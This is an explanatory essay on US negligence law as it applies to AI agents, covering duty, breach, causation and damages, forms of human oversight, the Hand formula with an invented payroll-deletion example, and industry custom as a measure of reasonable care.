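# The standard of care for AI agents: negligence, reasonable human oversight and the limits of both

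## Negligence law and AI agents: the basic terms

Negligence is the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or making purchases, with little step-by-step human instruction. When an agent causes harm, a court can ask whether the people behind it took reasonable care, as courts have long asked of drivers and surgeons. For an agent, much of that care is human oversight, which means any arrangement by which people approve, watch, stop or correct what the agent does.

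In an invented case, a payroll company runs an agent that deletes duplicate entries from its customers' files. One employee's job is to watch it. The agent also asks her permission before it changes anyone's bank details. On a busy afternoon, while she is working through forty of those requests, the agent deletes seven years of a small furniture maker's pay records. Nobody kept a backup, and the furniture maker sues.

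### What the furniture maker has to prove

The claimant has to prove four things: that the payroll company owed it a duty of care, that the company breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. Almost every American state uses this list. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, counted perhaps two exceptions. They noted with some surprise that a draft of the Restatement, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law, listed only three elements, leaving out duty. According to Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the claimant needs to show only that each element is more than 50 percent likely.

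The duty of care is the legal obligation to take care not to harm certain people in certain ways. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to avoid injuring anyone whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, or damaging that person's property, even if they have no contract with that person. Choi calls duty a non-issue in most cases, but Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, thinks duty is where the law on agents most urgently needs to change, because courts in some states still dismiss claims at this stage when the harm looks unforeseeable.

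The duty of care determines whether the payroll company had to be careful towards this customer at all, and the standard of care determines how much care it had to take. A breach is conduct that falls below that standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives examples of two different standards. A motorist owes pedestrians reasonable care, while a doctor owes patients the care and prudence that prevail in the medical community. Nobody would seriously deny that a payroll company must take some care with its customers' files, so the dispute would be over whether one employee with a queue in front of her was enough.

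Causation has two parts. First, the furniture maker must show that it would still have its records if the company had not been careless. This can be hard. If the deletion took two seconds, the company will argue that even an employee watching the screen would have been too late to stop it. If the court agrees, the employee's inattention did not cause the loss. The furniture maker might have a stronger argument about the missing backup, or about the fact that the agent needed permission to change a bank account number but not to delete seven years of records. The second part, proximate cause, requires a close enough connection between the carelessness and the harm. Typically, a defendant is liable only for injuries that it could reasonably have anticipated.

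Damage is the least certain of the four elements here, because lost records are neither bodily injury nor physical damage to property, and American courts have not agreed on how to treat them.

### The reasonable person

The usual standard of care is what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the circumstances, which a jury usually decides. The test is objective, so it doesn't matter whether the defendant was doing her best. Choi gives the example that the law expects the same care from a professional racing driver and a teenager with a new licence. By the same logic, an unpaid hobbyist who builds AI models has to know what any reasonably prudent builder would know, and can't plead ignorance of a common technique. Following industry practice doesn't help a defendant if the whole industry is lagging. But nobody has to adopt cutting-edge research that practitioners have yet to settle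 on.

The test depends partly on a person's role. Choi suggests that a court might measure a model builder against someone with the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, and a person who cleans training data against a high school or college graduate. The payroll employee could not excuse herself by saying that she was new to the job. The test also takes circumstances into account, so she could point to the forty requests, but those count against her employer, which decided how much work to give one person. Courts often judge such a decision by comparing the cost of the missing precaution with the risk it would have removed.

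Choi questions how well this will work. He argues that reasonableness is a good standard where a community shares norms, but that software developers have disagreed for years about what reasonable practice is.

An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot owe a duty, own property or pay damages. Some American legislatures want to keep it that way. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws against AI personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to recognise personhood in artificial intelligence, plants, land or weather. Part of the motive is liability. The Oklahoma bill's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI".

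California addressed the same worry more directly. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Legislature passed the rule in 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else shares the fault. Even without such a statute, Choi thinks the "it acted on its own" defence looks weak, since a developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls probably remains responsible for what follows.

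### Developers, deployers and users

The remaining parties are people and their firms. The developer builds the model or the agent, the deployer puts it to work, and the user gives it tasks. The payroll company is a deployer. It probably bought its agent from a developer, and the user is the staff member who told the agent to clear out the duplicates. One firm can be all three, as when a bank builds an agent for its own staff.

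Legal writers use these terms inconsistently. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch mostly refers to developers and deployers, but his shorter essay, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), refers to developers and users, and includes a doctor who relies on an AI tool among the users. How a court divides the blame among these parties is a separate question. The furniture maker may well sue both companies and leave them to dispute their shares of it.

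### Forms of oversight

People oversee agents in four main ways, and a firm can combine them.

With approval before each action, the agent proposes a step and waits until a person agrees. This can prevent a harmful step, provided that the person reads the request. With live monitoring, the agent acts while someone watches and can stop it, which works only if that person notices the problem in time. With review afterwards, a person checks records of what the agent did. This is too late to prevent the first mistake, but it may catch the mistake before the agent repeats it many times, and sometimes the reviewer can undo the damage. Limits set in advance, such as a spending cap or an account without permission to delete, restrict what the agent can do. They work even when nobody is watching, but only against dangers that somebody anticipated.

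The payroll company required approval for bank details and monitored everything else live, and it gave both jobs to the same person. A limit on deletions would have cost the company very little.

These arrangements can also be sorted by what the human still does. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five roles for the user as the agent's autonomy rises: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that a developer can choose the level of autonomy deliberately, separately from how capable the agent is. If so, two firms could run equally capable agents, one with an approver and the other with an observer, because somebody decided on that difference. In a negligence case, a court can ask whether that decision was reasonable.

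### How much the agent decides for itself

Abungu uses a scale of autonomy from *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The scale ranks systems by how much control passes from people to the model. Abungu numbers the levels from 0 to 4, and the last column of the table shows what the payroll software might look like at each one.

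| Level | Name | What the model decides | The payroll software at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Writes a summary of each record for staff to read |
| 1 | Router | Which of several ready-made paths the program follows | Labels a record "duplicate" or "keep", and ordinary code does the rest |
| 2 | Tool call | Which tool to use and what to feed into it | Picks a search tool and search terms for a step that a programmer laid down |
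| 3 | Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Plans the whole clean-up and carries it out with the tools it has |
| 4 | Fully autonomous agent | All of that, and it also writes and runs new code | Writes its own deletion program and runs it |

The problem arises at levels 3 and 4. Up to level 2, people still set the overall sequence of steps, so a careful programmer can check the possible paths before the system runs, and a court can treat the result much like other software. At level 3, the agent produces the sequence as it runs, so nobody can check it beforehand, and people can only take care by testing the agent, limiting it or watching it. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risk grows with each level and that developers should stop short of the top one.

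Abungu wrote in the spring of 2026 that no level 4 agent was publicly available, and *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of definitions from September 2026, also describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation. Whether any agent has reached level 4 depends a good deal on how the level is worded. If the test is whether the model writes and runs new code, programming agents routinely pass it, including Anthropic's Claude Code, whose teams of agents Abungu places at level 3. Mitchell and colleagues also give a stricter version, in which the system writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that version, the answer depends on what limits the deployer set and whether they hold, and a negligence court would probably ask much the same questions.

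The scale still helps show which systems a writer means. Abungu covers only levels 3 and 4. Herbosch defines agents more broadly to include those that people partly supervise, arguing that liability rules have to deal with both kinds. The payroll agent, with its one distracted supervisor, falls under Herbosch's definition.

### Other routes to compensation

Negligence is the default, but three related doctrines can also make a defendant liable. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm whether or not it was careless. Under product liability, a commercial seller pays for injuries caused by a defect in its product, in principle without proof that the seller was negligent. Under vicarious liability, one party pays for another's wrong because of their relationship, as when an employer pays for harm that an employee carelessly causes on the job.

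The furniture maker would use the last of these, since the payroll company has more money than its employee does. It could also claim that the company itself was careless in how it set up the supervision. It is uncertain whether an agent counts as a "product", and Abungu gives this as one reason to focus on negligence, which an injured person can claim either way. Some scholars would prefer strict liability for agents, mainly because careful people still cause harm.

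### American law, and the trouble with lost data

Most of the writing on negligence and AI agents concerns the United States, so American law is the main example here. The leading AI developers are based there, and the country has a great deal of case law on accidents, although van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any on companies that build general-purpose AI models. Each of the fifty states has its own tort law (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence), and judges made most of it case by case. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect many of their points to apply in Britain and Canada, and some in Germany and France.

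States differ widely over pure economic loss, which is often harder to recover than the cost of an injury or damaged property. Farnsworth (2016), in *The Economic Loss Rule*, defines it as "a loss of money and nothing else". For example, if a trucker wrecks a bridge and a restaurant on the far side loses customers, the restaurant generally cannot recover its losses from the trucker. Farnsworth, who led the American Law Institute's restatement of this area, rejects the idea that money matters less than physical safety, citing the victims of the fraudster Bernard Madoff. He finds two better reasons for the restriction. People who have a contract can use it to decide who bears which loss, and courts are wary of liability with no obvious stopping point. He would limit the rule to barring negligence claims for pure economic loss caused by carelessness in negotiating or performing a contract.

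Even the narrow rule works against the furniture maker, because it has a contract with the payroll company. Its best argument is that the records were property and the agent destroyed them. A Massachusetts trial judge accepted a similar argument in February 2026, in a case reported in Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Negligence* (2026). A ransomware attack had deprived Calvary Design Team of its stored data until it paid the ransom, and it sued a consultant and a data storage company. The judge held that a company's complete loss of its data, even temporarily, was tangible enough to count as property damage. The ruling only let the claim proceed, so Calvary still has to prove it.

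The Supreme Court of New Hampshire reached the opposite result in *Mentis Sciences, Inc. v. Pittsburgh Networks, LLC* (2020). An engineering firm paid $15,864 a year for computer support that included data backup. A piece of storage hardware failed, no proper backup existed, and the firm said it lost millions of dollars. It recovered $40,000 under the contract, but the court rejected its negligence claim because any duty to back up the data came only from the contract.

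A state supreme court carries more weight than a trial judge ruling at an early stage, though neither ruling binds courts in the other state. The furniture maker could also try to distinguish its case from the New Hampshire one. It could argue that deleting a file is closer to damaging property than to breaking a promise to back it up, and that the duty not to damage other people's property doesn't depend on a contract. That argument might work, but the New Hampshire contract excluded liability for lost data, and so did the Massachusetts consultant's, at least for consequential losses. The furniture maker's lawyer would first want to check the payroll company's terms of service for a similar exclusion.

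## Weighing the cost of oversight against the risk of harm

American courts often decide how much care was enough by using a formula from *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947), a case from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court based in New York. That case also concerned human oversight, since a barge had sunk while nobody was aboard and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone there.

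### A barge with nobody aboard

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier on the Hudson, loaded with flour. Its owner, the Conners Marine Company, had hired it out to a railroad along with a bargee, an attendant who apparently worked from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. Five other barges were tied up outside it, so its lines to the pier held all six.

On the afternoon of January 4, in a strong north wind, a tug came to fetch a barge from the next pier, and its crew needed to throw off a line that was in the way. A deckhand from the tug and a "harbormaster" from the company that had chartered the tug first went aboard the barges and adjusted the mooring lines. They were satisfied with the result, but they had not secured the barges properly. The tug had backed off only about seventy-five feet when all six barges broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a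 hole near the barge's bottom. The barge tipped over, dumped its flour and sank.

The bargee had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon and was still away twenty-one hours later. He made up a story to explain his absence. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak.

Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, divided the loss according to what a bargee on board could have prevented. He saw no reason to think that the deckhand and the harbormaster would have listened if the bargee had objected to their work, so Conners could recover in full for the collision damage. But a bargee doing his job would have gone below, found the hole and called for help. If the bargee's absence was careless, Conners, the tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug would each bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

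Earlier courts had disagreed about absent bargees. One had blamed the owner of a cargo boat whose bargee went ashore for breakfast while dock workers cast off her lines. Another had excused the owner of a barge whose bargee was away from 9 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. on his own business. In a third case the bargee was aboard but asleep. Hand concluded that there could be no general rule, because the owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under what lawyers now call the Hand formula, an owner is negligent if he omits a precaution when B is less than P times L.

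Hand used no figures. He reasoned from the circumstances: the harbour was crowded, the January days were short, and wartime traffic kept the barges constantly on the move, so somebody was likely to do hurried, careless work. He weighed this against the bargee's freedom, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night, and whether the custom of the harbour might decide that. The Second Circuit held only that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. Most of his twenty-one hours away may therefore not have mattered. His absence counted because it included the working day, when the danger was greatest and watching the barge was his job.

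### How much care is enough

As Hand wrote it, the formula compares the cost of a precaution with the whole risk, but few precautions remove the whole risk. The bargee, for instance, could have prevented the sinking but not the collision. It makes more sense to compare the cost of a precaution with the part of the expected loss that it removes. This comparison also suits agents, because a firm usually chooses how many actions to check and how long to spend on each, rather than choosing between complete oversight and none.

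Economists write this version as follows. Let *x* be the amount of oversight, C(*x*) its cost, p(*x*) the probability of harm with that much oversight, and L the loss if the harm happens. The best amount of oversight is the one that makes the total as small as possible:

C(*x*) + p(*x*)L

Herbosch describes the economic aim of negligence law as minimising the combined burden of care and injuries. This total is usually smallest where a little more oversight would cost as much as the expected loss it would prevent. At that point, C′(*x*) = −p′(*x*)L, where the prime (′) marks the rate at which each quantity changes as *x* grows. A firm that stops short of this point is negligent, because it has skipped oversight that was worth more than it would have cost. Reaching the point counts as reasonable care, even though some expected harm remains.

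The first hours of checking usually prevent more harm than later ones, so the best amount of checking is rarely the largest possible. Herbosch notes a similar pattern in training AI systems, where small gains in accuracy eventually take drastically more data and time. He adds that a deployer could in theory avoid damage by checking every output by hand, but would then lose much of the benefit of the agent. B should include that lost benefit as well as the reviewers' wages, much as it included the bargee's freedom.

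### A worked example

Suppose that the payroll company's agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $500,000 loss. (These figures are invented.) A loss happens about once every hundred days, so the expected loss is $5 per action, or $5,000 a day.

The company could pay people to review every action at a cost of $1 each. If the reviewers catch 30% of the errors, each review prevents $1.50 of expected loss, so skipping review would be careless. But if, after months of harmless requests, they approve actions out of habit and catch only 10%, each $1 review prevents only 50 cents of expected loss, and the company may skip it. Review prevents more loss than it costs only when reviewers catch more than 20% of the errors.

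In the example so far, every action is equally dangerous, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that 2% of the actions, or twenty a day, are permanent deletions, and that these carry 90% of the risk. Each deletion then carries $225 of expected loss. The company could give each one a slower review that costs $5 and catches 60% of the errors, which would prevent $135 of that expected loss. Each of the other 980 actions carries only about 51 cents of expected loss, so a $1 review would cost more than it saved even if the reviewer caught every error.

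| What the company does | Cost of review per day | Expected loss per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Reviews every action and catches 30% of errors | $1,000 | $3,500 | $4,500 |
| Reviews every action and catches 10% | $1,000 | $4,500 | $5,500 |
| Reviews deletions only and catches 60% | $100 | $2,300 | $2,400 |
| Reviews deletions as above, and everything else with a 30% catch rate | $1,080 | $2,150 | $3,230 |

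The last two rows show why the marginal version matters. Reviewing everything is better than reviewing nothing if the reviewers catch 30% of errors. But once the company reviews deletions properly, reviewing the rest would cost another $980 a day and prevent only $150 of loss.

On these figures, the payroll company should ask for approval mainly for the few actions that nobody can undo. This result would help the furniture maker's case, because the company asked for approval for changes to bank details but not for deletions.

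The example also implies that a company with worse reviewers has to do less reviewing. A company could let its reviewers start approving actions out of habit and then argue that review was pointless. But the catch rate depends partly on the company's own choices. Suppose that shorter shifts would add 25 cents to the cost of each review and bring the catch rate back from 10% to 30%. If every action carries $5 of risk, each review would then cost $1.25 and prevent $1.50 of loss. A claimant could point to review with shorter shifts as the precaution that the company omitted.

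A second difficulty is that the claimant must prove causation. Suppose the company should have reviewed every action but did not, and that the review would have caught 30% of errors. The company was careless, but the review would probably have missed the error anyway. If the claimant must show that causation is more than 50% likely, that statistic alone is not enough. She would need evidence about the particular error, for example that it was obvious. If the missing review was instead the slower review of deletions, which catches 60% of errors, the statistic would support her claim. Hand dealt with a version of this problem in court when he separated the collision from the sinking. Herbosch compares the uncertainty to that in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that better treatment would have saved the patient.

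### When nobody knows the probability

A real company would not know that the risk was 1 in 100,000. In his critique *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin, a lawyer who works on AI governance, doubts that courts can apply the Hand formula to current AI systems, because they don't fail as predictably as mechanical tools do. An engineer may be able to trace an ordinary accident to a sheared bolt and work out what a reasonable professional would have foreseen, but even the developer may be unable to explain an AI failure. Htin fears that courts will then infer from the accident itself that someone must have omitted a precaution.

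Hindsight can distort the estimate of P, which is the probability of the accident as it looked beforehand. Once the records are gone, a jury will find it hard to believe that the chance was ever 1 in 100,000. There may also be more than one P to estimate. Herbosch gives the example of a tool that reads patients' scans. It can raise a false alarm, which leads to unnecessary tests, or miss a tumour, which can do serious harm. An overall accuracy rate would combine the two errors, although L is much greater for a missed tumour. The developer can't simply make the tool flag more scans, because too many false alarms would give its human supervisors too much to check.

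Still, a rough estimate of P is often enough for a court. In the worked example, reviewing deletions prevents losses worth 27 times its cost, so the company should have reviewed them even if it had overstated the danger twentyfold. Reviewing every action, at a 30% catch rate, prevents losses worth only one and a half times its cost. If the true risk were 40% lower than the estimate, the company would have no duty to do it. Uncertainty about P matters least when a precaution is cheap and the potential loss is large, as in many of the cases where a claimant would want to sue.

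Better data would help when the cost of oversight and the risk of harm are close. Htin proposes that deployers report serious failures and near misses to a central database, much as the American drug regulator collects reports of side effects. Insurers could also provide some of this data, since they see claims from many firms and must price the risk. If a safety measure costs less than it saves in premiums, the firm has a reason to buy it. These ideas are sensible, but there will always be the least data on the newest agents. A firm that has just replaced its model cannot assume that the old model's error rate still applies.

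### Very large losses, and many copies of one agent

A small probability does not excuse a defendant if the possible loss is large enough and the precaution is cheap. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example with a disaster that would cost $200 billion. A developer can choose among three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Chance of the disaster |
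|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% |

Under the marginal version of the formula, a reasonable developer would buy the comprehensive programme, because each upgrade costs less than the expected loss it prevents. The basic programme prevents $2 billion of expected loss. Upgrading to the advanced programme costs another $40 million and prevents another $1 billion, and upgrading from there to the comprehensive programme costs another $150 million and prevents another $800 million.

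The developer may see it differently because it cannot lose more than its total assets, which Ramakrishnan supposes are worth $5 billion. For the developer, the step from basic to advanced saves only half a percent of that, or $25 million, and costs $40 million. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence handles this problem better than strict liability. Under strict liability the developer pays whenever the disaster happens, but under negligence it can hope to escape liability by taking enough care, which gives it a further reason to spend on safety.

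That is an advantage, but on his own figures it isn't enough to make the developer adopt the best programme. With no safety programme at all, the developer's expected loss is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million. It would not spend $200 million to avoid that, even if the comprehensive programme guaranteed that it would never have to pay. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable, the incentive works, because the developer could protect itself completely from liability for $50 million. A court can still use the Hand formula to decide what the developer should have done, but for losses on this scale the threat of a lawsuit may not make the developer do it.

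A different problem arises when many firms run copies of the same agent. Suppose a thousand firms each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing $500,000, so their combined expected loss is $500,000 a year. If the failures are independent, about one firm suffers a loss each year, and insurance can easily cover it. If all the copies share one flaw, they might all fail on the same day, at a total cost of $500 million, after many years without a loss. Multiplying P by L gives the same expected loss in both cases. A court that cares about the difference has to account for it some other way, for example by treating the combined loss as worse than a thousand separate ones.

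The result also depends on whose costs and benefits the court compares. None of the thousand firms would spend $100,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $500, but the developer could buy the same protection once for all of them and prevent up to $500,000 of expected loss. Htin similarly argues that making a model understandable costs a developer much less than supervising an opaque one costs all its customers.

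### When no human can check the output

Htin objects that B, the burden of oversight, in some cases "effectively approaches infinity". He imagines a hospital that uses an AI tool to find tumours of a kind that no doctor has seen before. B is the time and effort a doctor needs to verify each result. But the hospital bought the tool because it finds patterns in the pixels that human eyes cannot see, so the doctor cannot verify a result however long she looks. Either the formula cannot be applied, or the hospital is not negligent under it, because no precaution with an infinite burden can be worth taking. Htin sees a similar problem for developers, who cannot inspect billions of parameters line by line as a programmer inspects code.

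The argument identifies a real weakness in laws that simply require a human to be present, but it is less convincing as an objection to the Hand formula. The marginal version of the formula handles the case without any infinite quantity. If the doctor can't see what the tool sees, an hour of her time has an ordinary price but doesn't reduce the probability of harm, because she would catch none of the tool's errors. The hospital therefore has no duty to make her review the scan, which seems right. The court can then ask whether some other precaution would have reduced the risk.

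According to Herbosch, people who can't follow a system's reasoning can still check its output by another method, if one exists. Often one does. A doctor who can't see the pattern an AI tool detected on a scan may be able to order a biopsy. Someone can compare two payroll records before the agent deletes one, even without understanding why the agent flagged them as duplicates. Htin's objection is strongest where there is no second method, or where it is so slow or dangerous that people would have to rely on the tool anyway.

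Htin would also keep the formula, but he would redefine B as a set of processes that a court can verify. A deployer would have to design the human's job around what people can actually do. For example, a sentencing system might make the judge write down her own reasoning before it shows her a risk score. The deployer would also have to train its staff on how the system fails, and the developer would have to follow a recognised technical standard. These suggestions are useful, and a court could weigh each against its cost.

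Two parts of the proposal go too far. Htin says that if a deployer skips the design steps to save money and harm follows, the breach will be "mathematically evident". But a low burden of precautions (B) and a large loss (L) do not establish a breach without the probability of harm (P) and some reason to think that the omitted steps would have reduced it. Inferring the breach from the harm is the mistake he warns courts against. He also says that for a developer, B should be the cost of complying with the standard. That would be easier to measure, but it would let whoever wrote the standard decide how much safety is worth paying for, and leave the court mostly checking compliance.

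### Precautions other than review

Human review is only one of the precautions a firm can take, and it may not be the best one. In the payroll case, nobody kept a backup. Suppose a backup would have cost $200 a day and removed 95% of the risk from deletions, because staff could restore whatever the agent deleted by mistake. It would have prevented $4,275 of expected loss a day and, by itself, brought the daily total down to $925, compared with the $2,400 the company could reach by reviewing deletions.

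The backup would also make review less valuable, because it would cut the expected loss per deletion from $225 to $11.25. A $5 review with a 60% catch rate would then prevent $6.75 of expected loss, so it would be barely worth doing, and it would not be worth doing if the catch rate fell below about 44%. A company with good technical limits may therefore owe less human supervision than one without them. Its lawyers would benefit from presenting the limits and the supervision together, and the claimant's lawyers from looking for the cheapest missing precaution.

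Some legal writers already treat technical design as part of the evidence of care. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts use an agent's safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care, so that they can trace harm to the people who made the relevant choices. Herbosch argues that a deployer shows more care by choosing an agent whose reasoning people can follow, because the same amount of supervision will then prevent more harm. In the worked example, a more explainable agent would raise the catch rate without raising the cost of each review.

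Sometimes no precaution is good enough. Herbosch argues that where people cannot supervise an agent, the court should look at the decision to use it and to keep relying on it. The Hand formula can account for this if B includes the benefit the firm would lose by doing without the agent. Suppose the payroll agent saves $3 per action compared with human clerks, whose own mistakes cost an average of $1 per action. Without review or backups, the agent's mistakes cost $5, so using it saves $3 but adds $4 of expected loss, which is careless. If the company reviews deletions, the expected loss and the cost of review total $2.40. That is $1.40 more than the clerks' mistakes cost, but less than the $3 saved, so using the agent becomes reasonable. Herbosch also thinks a firm might be negligent for refusing to use an agent that does better than people under proper supervision.

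Commentators disagree about whether courts will examine the decision to deploy. Ramakrishnan discusses an argument by Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI. Weil says that negligence cannot cover failures that current science cannot predict or prevent, because a court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be a failure of care. He seems right that the concept of negligence allows this. But judges usually ask how carefully someone carried on an activity, and much more rarely whether they should have carried it on at all. Ramakrishnan's own example is a truck driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier and so puts more pedestrians at risk. Few judges, if any, would let a jury hold the driver liable for that choice.

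### Fairness as well as cost

The main alternative to judging reasonable care by comparing costs is corrective justice, which treats negligence as a wrong that one person does to another and damages as a way to put it right. On this view, it is not enough to show that a precaution would have cost more than it saved, because the company saves the money and the customer suffers the loss. In the worked example, a company with inattentive reviewers can save $1,000 a day by stopping review, while its customers' expected losses rise by $500. Under the Hand formula, this is reasonable because the saving exceeds the added loss. A judge applying corrective justice might ask why customers should bear a greater risk of loss so that the company can save money.

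The difference would probably be greatest where the harm is a physical injury and the benefits go to other people. Suppose a medical agent helps thousands of patients and seriously injures a few, and closer supervision would prevent the injuries but make the agent too slow to help most of the others. The Hand formula counts the benefits to the many in full. An injured patient could reply that helping other people doesn't justify injuring her. She might win that argument if the hospital had exposed her to a serious danger it could have removed, but the argument is harder to make if the hospital treated all its patients alike and she stood to benefit as much as anyone.

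Ramakrishnan believes that ideas about justice between the two parties lie at the core of tort law, but he mostly sets them aside when he writes about advanced AI. One reason is that for enormous risks, such as a biological catastrophe, preventing harm plausibly matters more than fairness between two litigants. He adds that even someone who cares only about rights should worry about a liability rule that deprives third parties of tools they need to protect themselves.

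Hand's opinion gives some support to each view. He introduced the algebra as something that might make the idea clearer. He did not return to it when he reached his decision, writing that having a bargee aboard during working hours was "a fair requirement".

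## Industry custom, technical standards and statutes as measures of reasonable care

A court that applies the Hand formula needs estimates of cost and risk that both sides may lack. It can instead measure care by what firms in the industry ordinarily do, what a technical standard recommends, or what a statute requires. A defendant can lose a negligence case solely because it broke a safety statute, but it rarely wins one just by showing that it followed custom, a standard or a statute.

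### Two tugs without working radios

The leading case on custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Learned Hand decided fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were taking coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York, each with three barges in tow. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The next day a gale caught them off New Jersey. Each tug lost the last barge in its line, though the crews survived.

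The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts at ten every morning and evening. The morning forecast mentioned increasing winds, and four other tows went into the Breakwater that afternoon. The evening forecast was worse, and the master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have gone in too if he had heard a similar one. He didn't hear it because his radio was broken, as was the one on the *Hooper*. The radios belonged to the masters personally. Hand called them "partly a toy, partly a part of the equipment", and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

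Hand held that the industry's general failure to adopt radios was no defence. What most people do is usually reasonable, but an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Some precautions are so necessary that a defendant has no excuse for omitting them, even if everybody else does too. Hand also roughly compared cost and risk. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable if maintained, while loaded barges strung out over half a mile could hardly manoeuvre in weather that sturdier vessels would ride out.

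In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand found "no custom at all" on whether tugs should carry radios. One company supplied them to its tugs, and the rest left the matter to their crews. This made his decision easier, because he could say that the one company was right and the others too slack. He also said that courts could condemn a practice that everyone in a trade follows, but he did not need to do that to decide the case. Lawyers still usually cite it as a case in which a court overruled an industry's custom. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes it that way, saying that the tug lacked a radio when lacking one was common practice.

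Custom still counts as evidence. If every other payroll company keeps backups, the one that deleted the furniture maker's records will have trouble explaining why it didn't. If none does, the furniture maker has to explain why a whole industry passed up a precaution that costs $200 a day. The explanation may be that customers bear the loss and the contracts exclude liability for it, so the companies have little reason to spend the money. In that case, their shared habit is weak evidence that the precaution isn't worth buying.

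Both tugs had a radio on board, but nobody at the company was responsible for keeping it working. An employer that appoints someone to monitor an AI agent but never checks whether she has time to read its requests is in much the same position.

### Doctors, lawyers and perhaps AI developers

In medicine and law, custom usually sets the standard of care. The jury asks whether the doctor departed from what doctors customarily do, and it cannot decide that the custom itself is unreasonable. Choi explains that where a profession has several schools of thought, a practitioner who follows a minority school has taken due care, even if the other schools vehemently disagree.

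Courts sometimes find professionals negligent even when they followed the custom of their profession. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held ophthalmologists negligent for not testing a patient under forty for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test patients that young.

*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) examines whether the people who build AI models should get similar deference. Choi proposes three tests for treating an occupation as a profession. The field must be an inexact art that requires subjective judgment. Those judgments must carry a high risk of bad outcomes. And the occupation must serve a vital function in society, so that people would suffer if liability drove practitioners out. In earlier work, Choi had argued that software developers meet all three.

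Choi is less sure about AI. The risk of harm is clear, and builders use judgment when they choose a learning algorithm, its initial settings and the training data. But they mostly use the same family of methods and often reuse each other's choices, so experts may come to agree on what a competent builder does. If they do, courts won't need a special standard. On the third test, he thought in 2024 that society did not yet depend on AI as it does on ordinary software. He concluded that strict liability suited AI for the time being. Later, courts could apply the professional standard to matters of expert discretion and ordinary reasonable care wherever the experts agree.

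His shorter essay from the same year is more favorable to the professional standard, which he calls arguably a better fit while practices change so fast. The third test also becomes easier to meet as hospitals, banks and government offices rely more on AI systems.

The three tests don't account for who makes the custom. Medicine has many practitioners, most of whom have no stake in a given defendant's case, and licensing boards that can discipline them, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. If their custom were the legal standard, they would largely be writing the law that applies to them, and Hand said that a trade may never set its own tests.

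Choi's partial answer is that customary care is still a form of negligence, so experts would have to testify about what the custom is, which would tell the public more than it knows now. Courts could also still condemn obviously unacceptable practices, and he suggests compiling a list of the worst ones, as some bodies have begun to do for cybersecurity. A review of his article, in the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell, adds that the professional standard would strengthen the people inside AI companies who push for better practice.

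Sharma (2025) wants AI engineering to become a true profession, but doubts that changing the standard of care would achieve much by itself. She thinks the field first needs self-governing institutions and a change of culture. This seems right, because doctors' customs deserve some deference for the training and discipline behind them, while a court that deferred to AI developers today would mostly be deferring to the habits of a few firms.

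The professional standard would cover only some of the people in a lawsuit about an agent. The payroll employee and her company would still owe ordinary reasonable care. A doctor who uses an agent to treat patients would be held to medical custom, whatever standard courts apply to the agent's developer.

### The defence that every laboratory has the same problem

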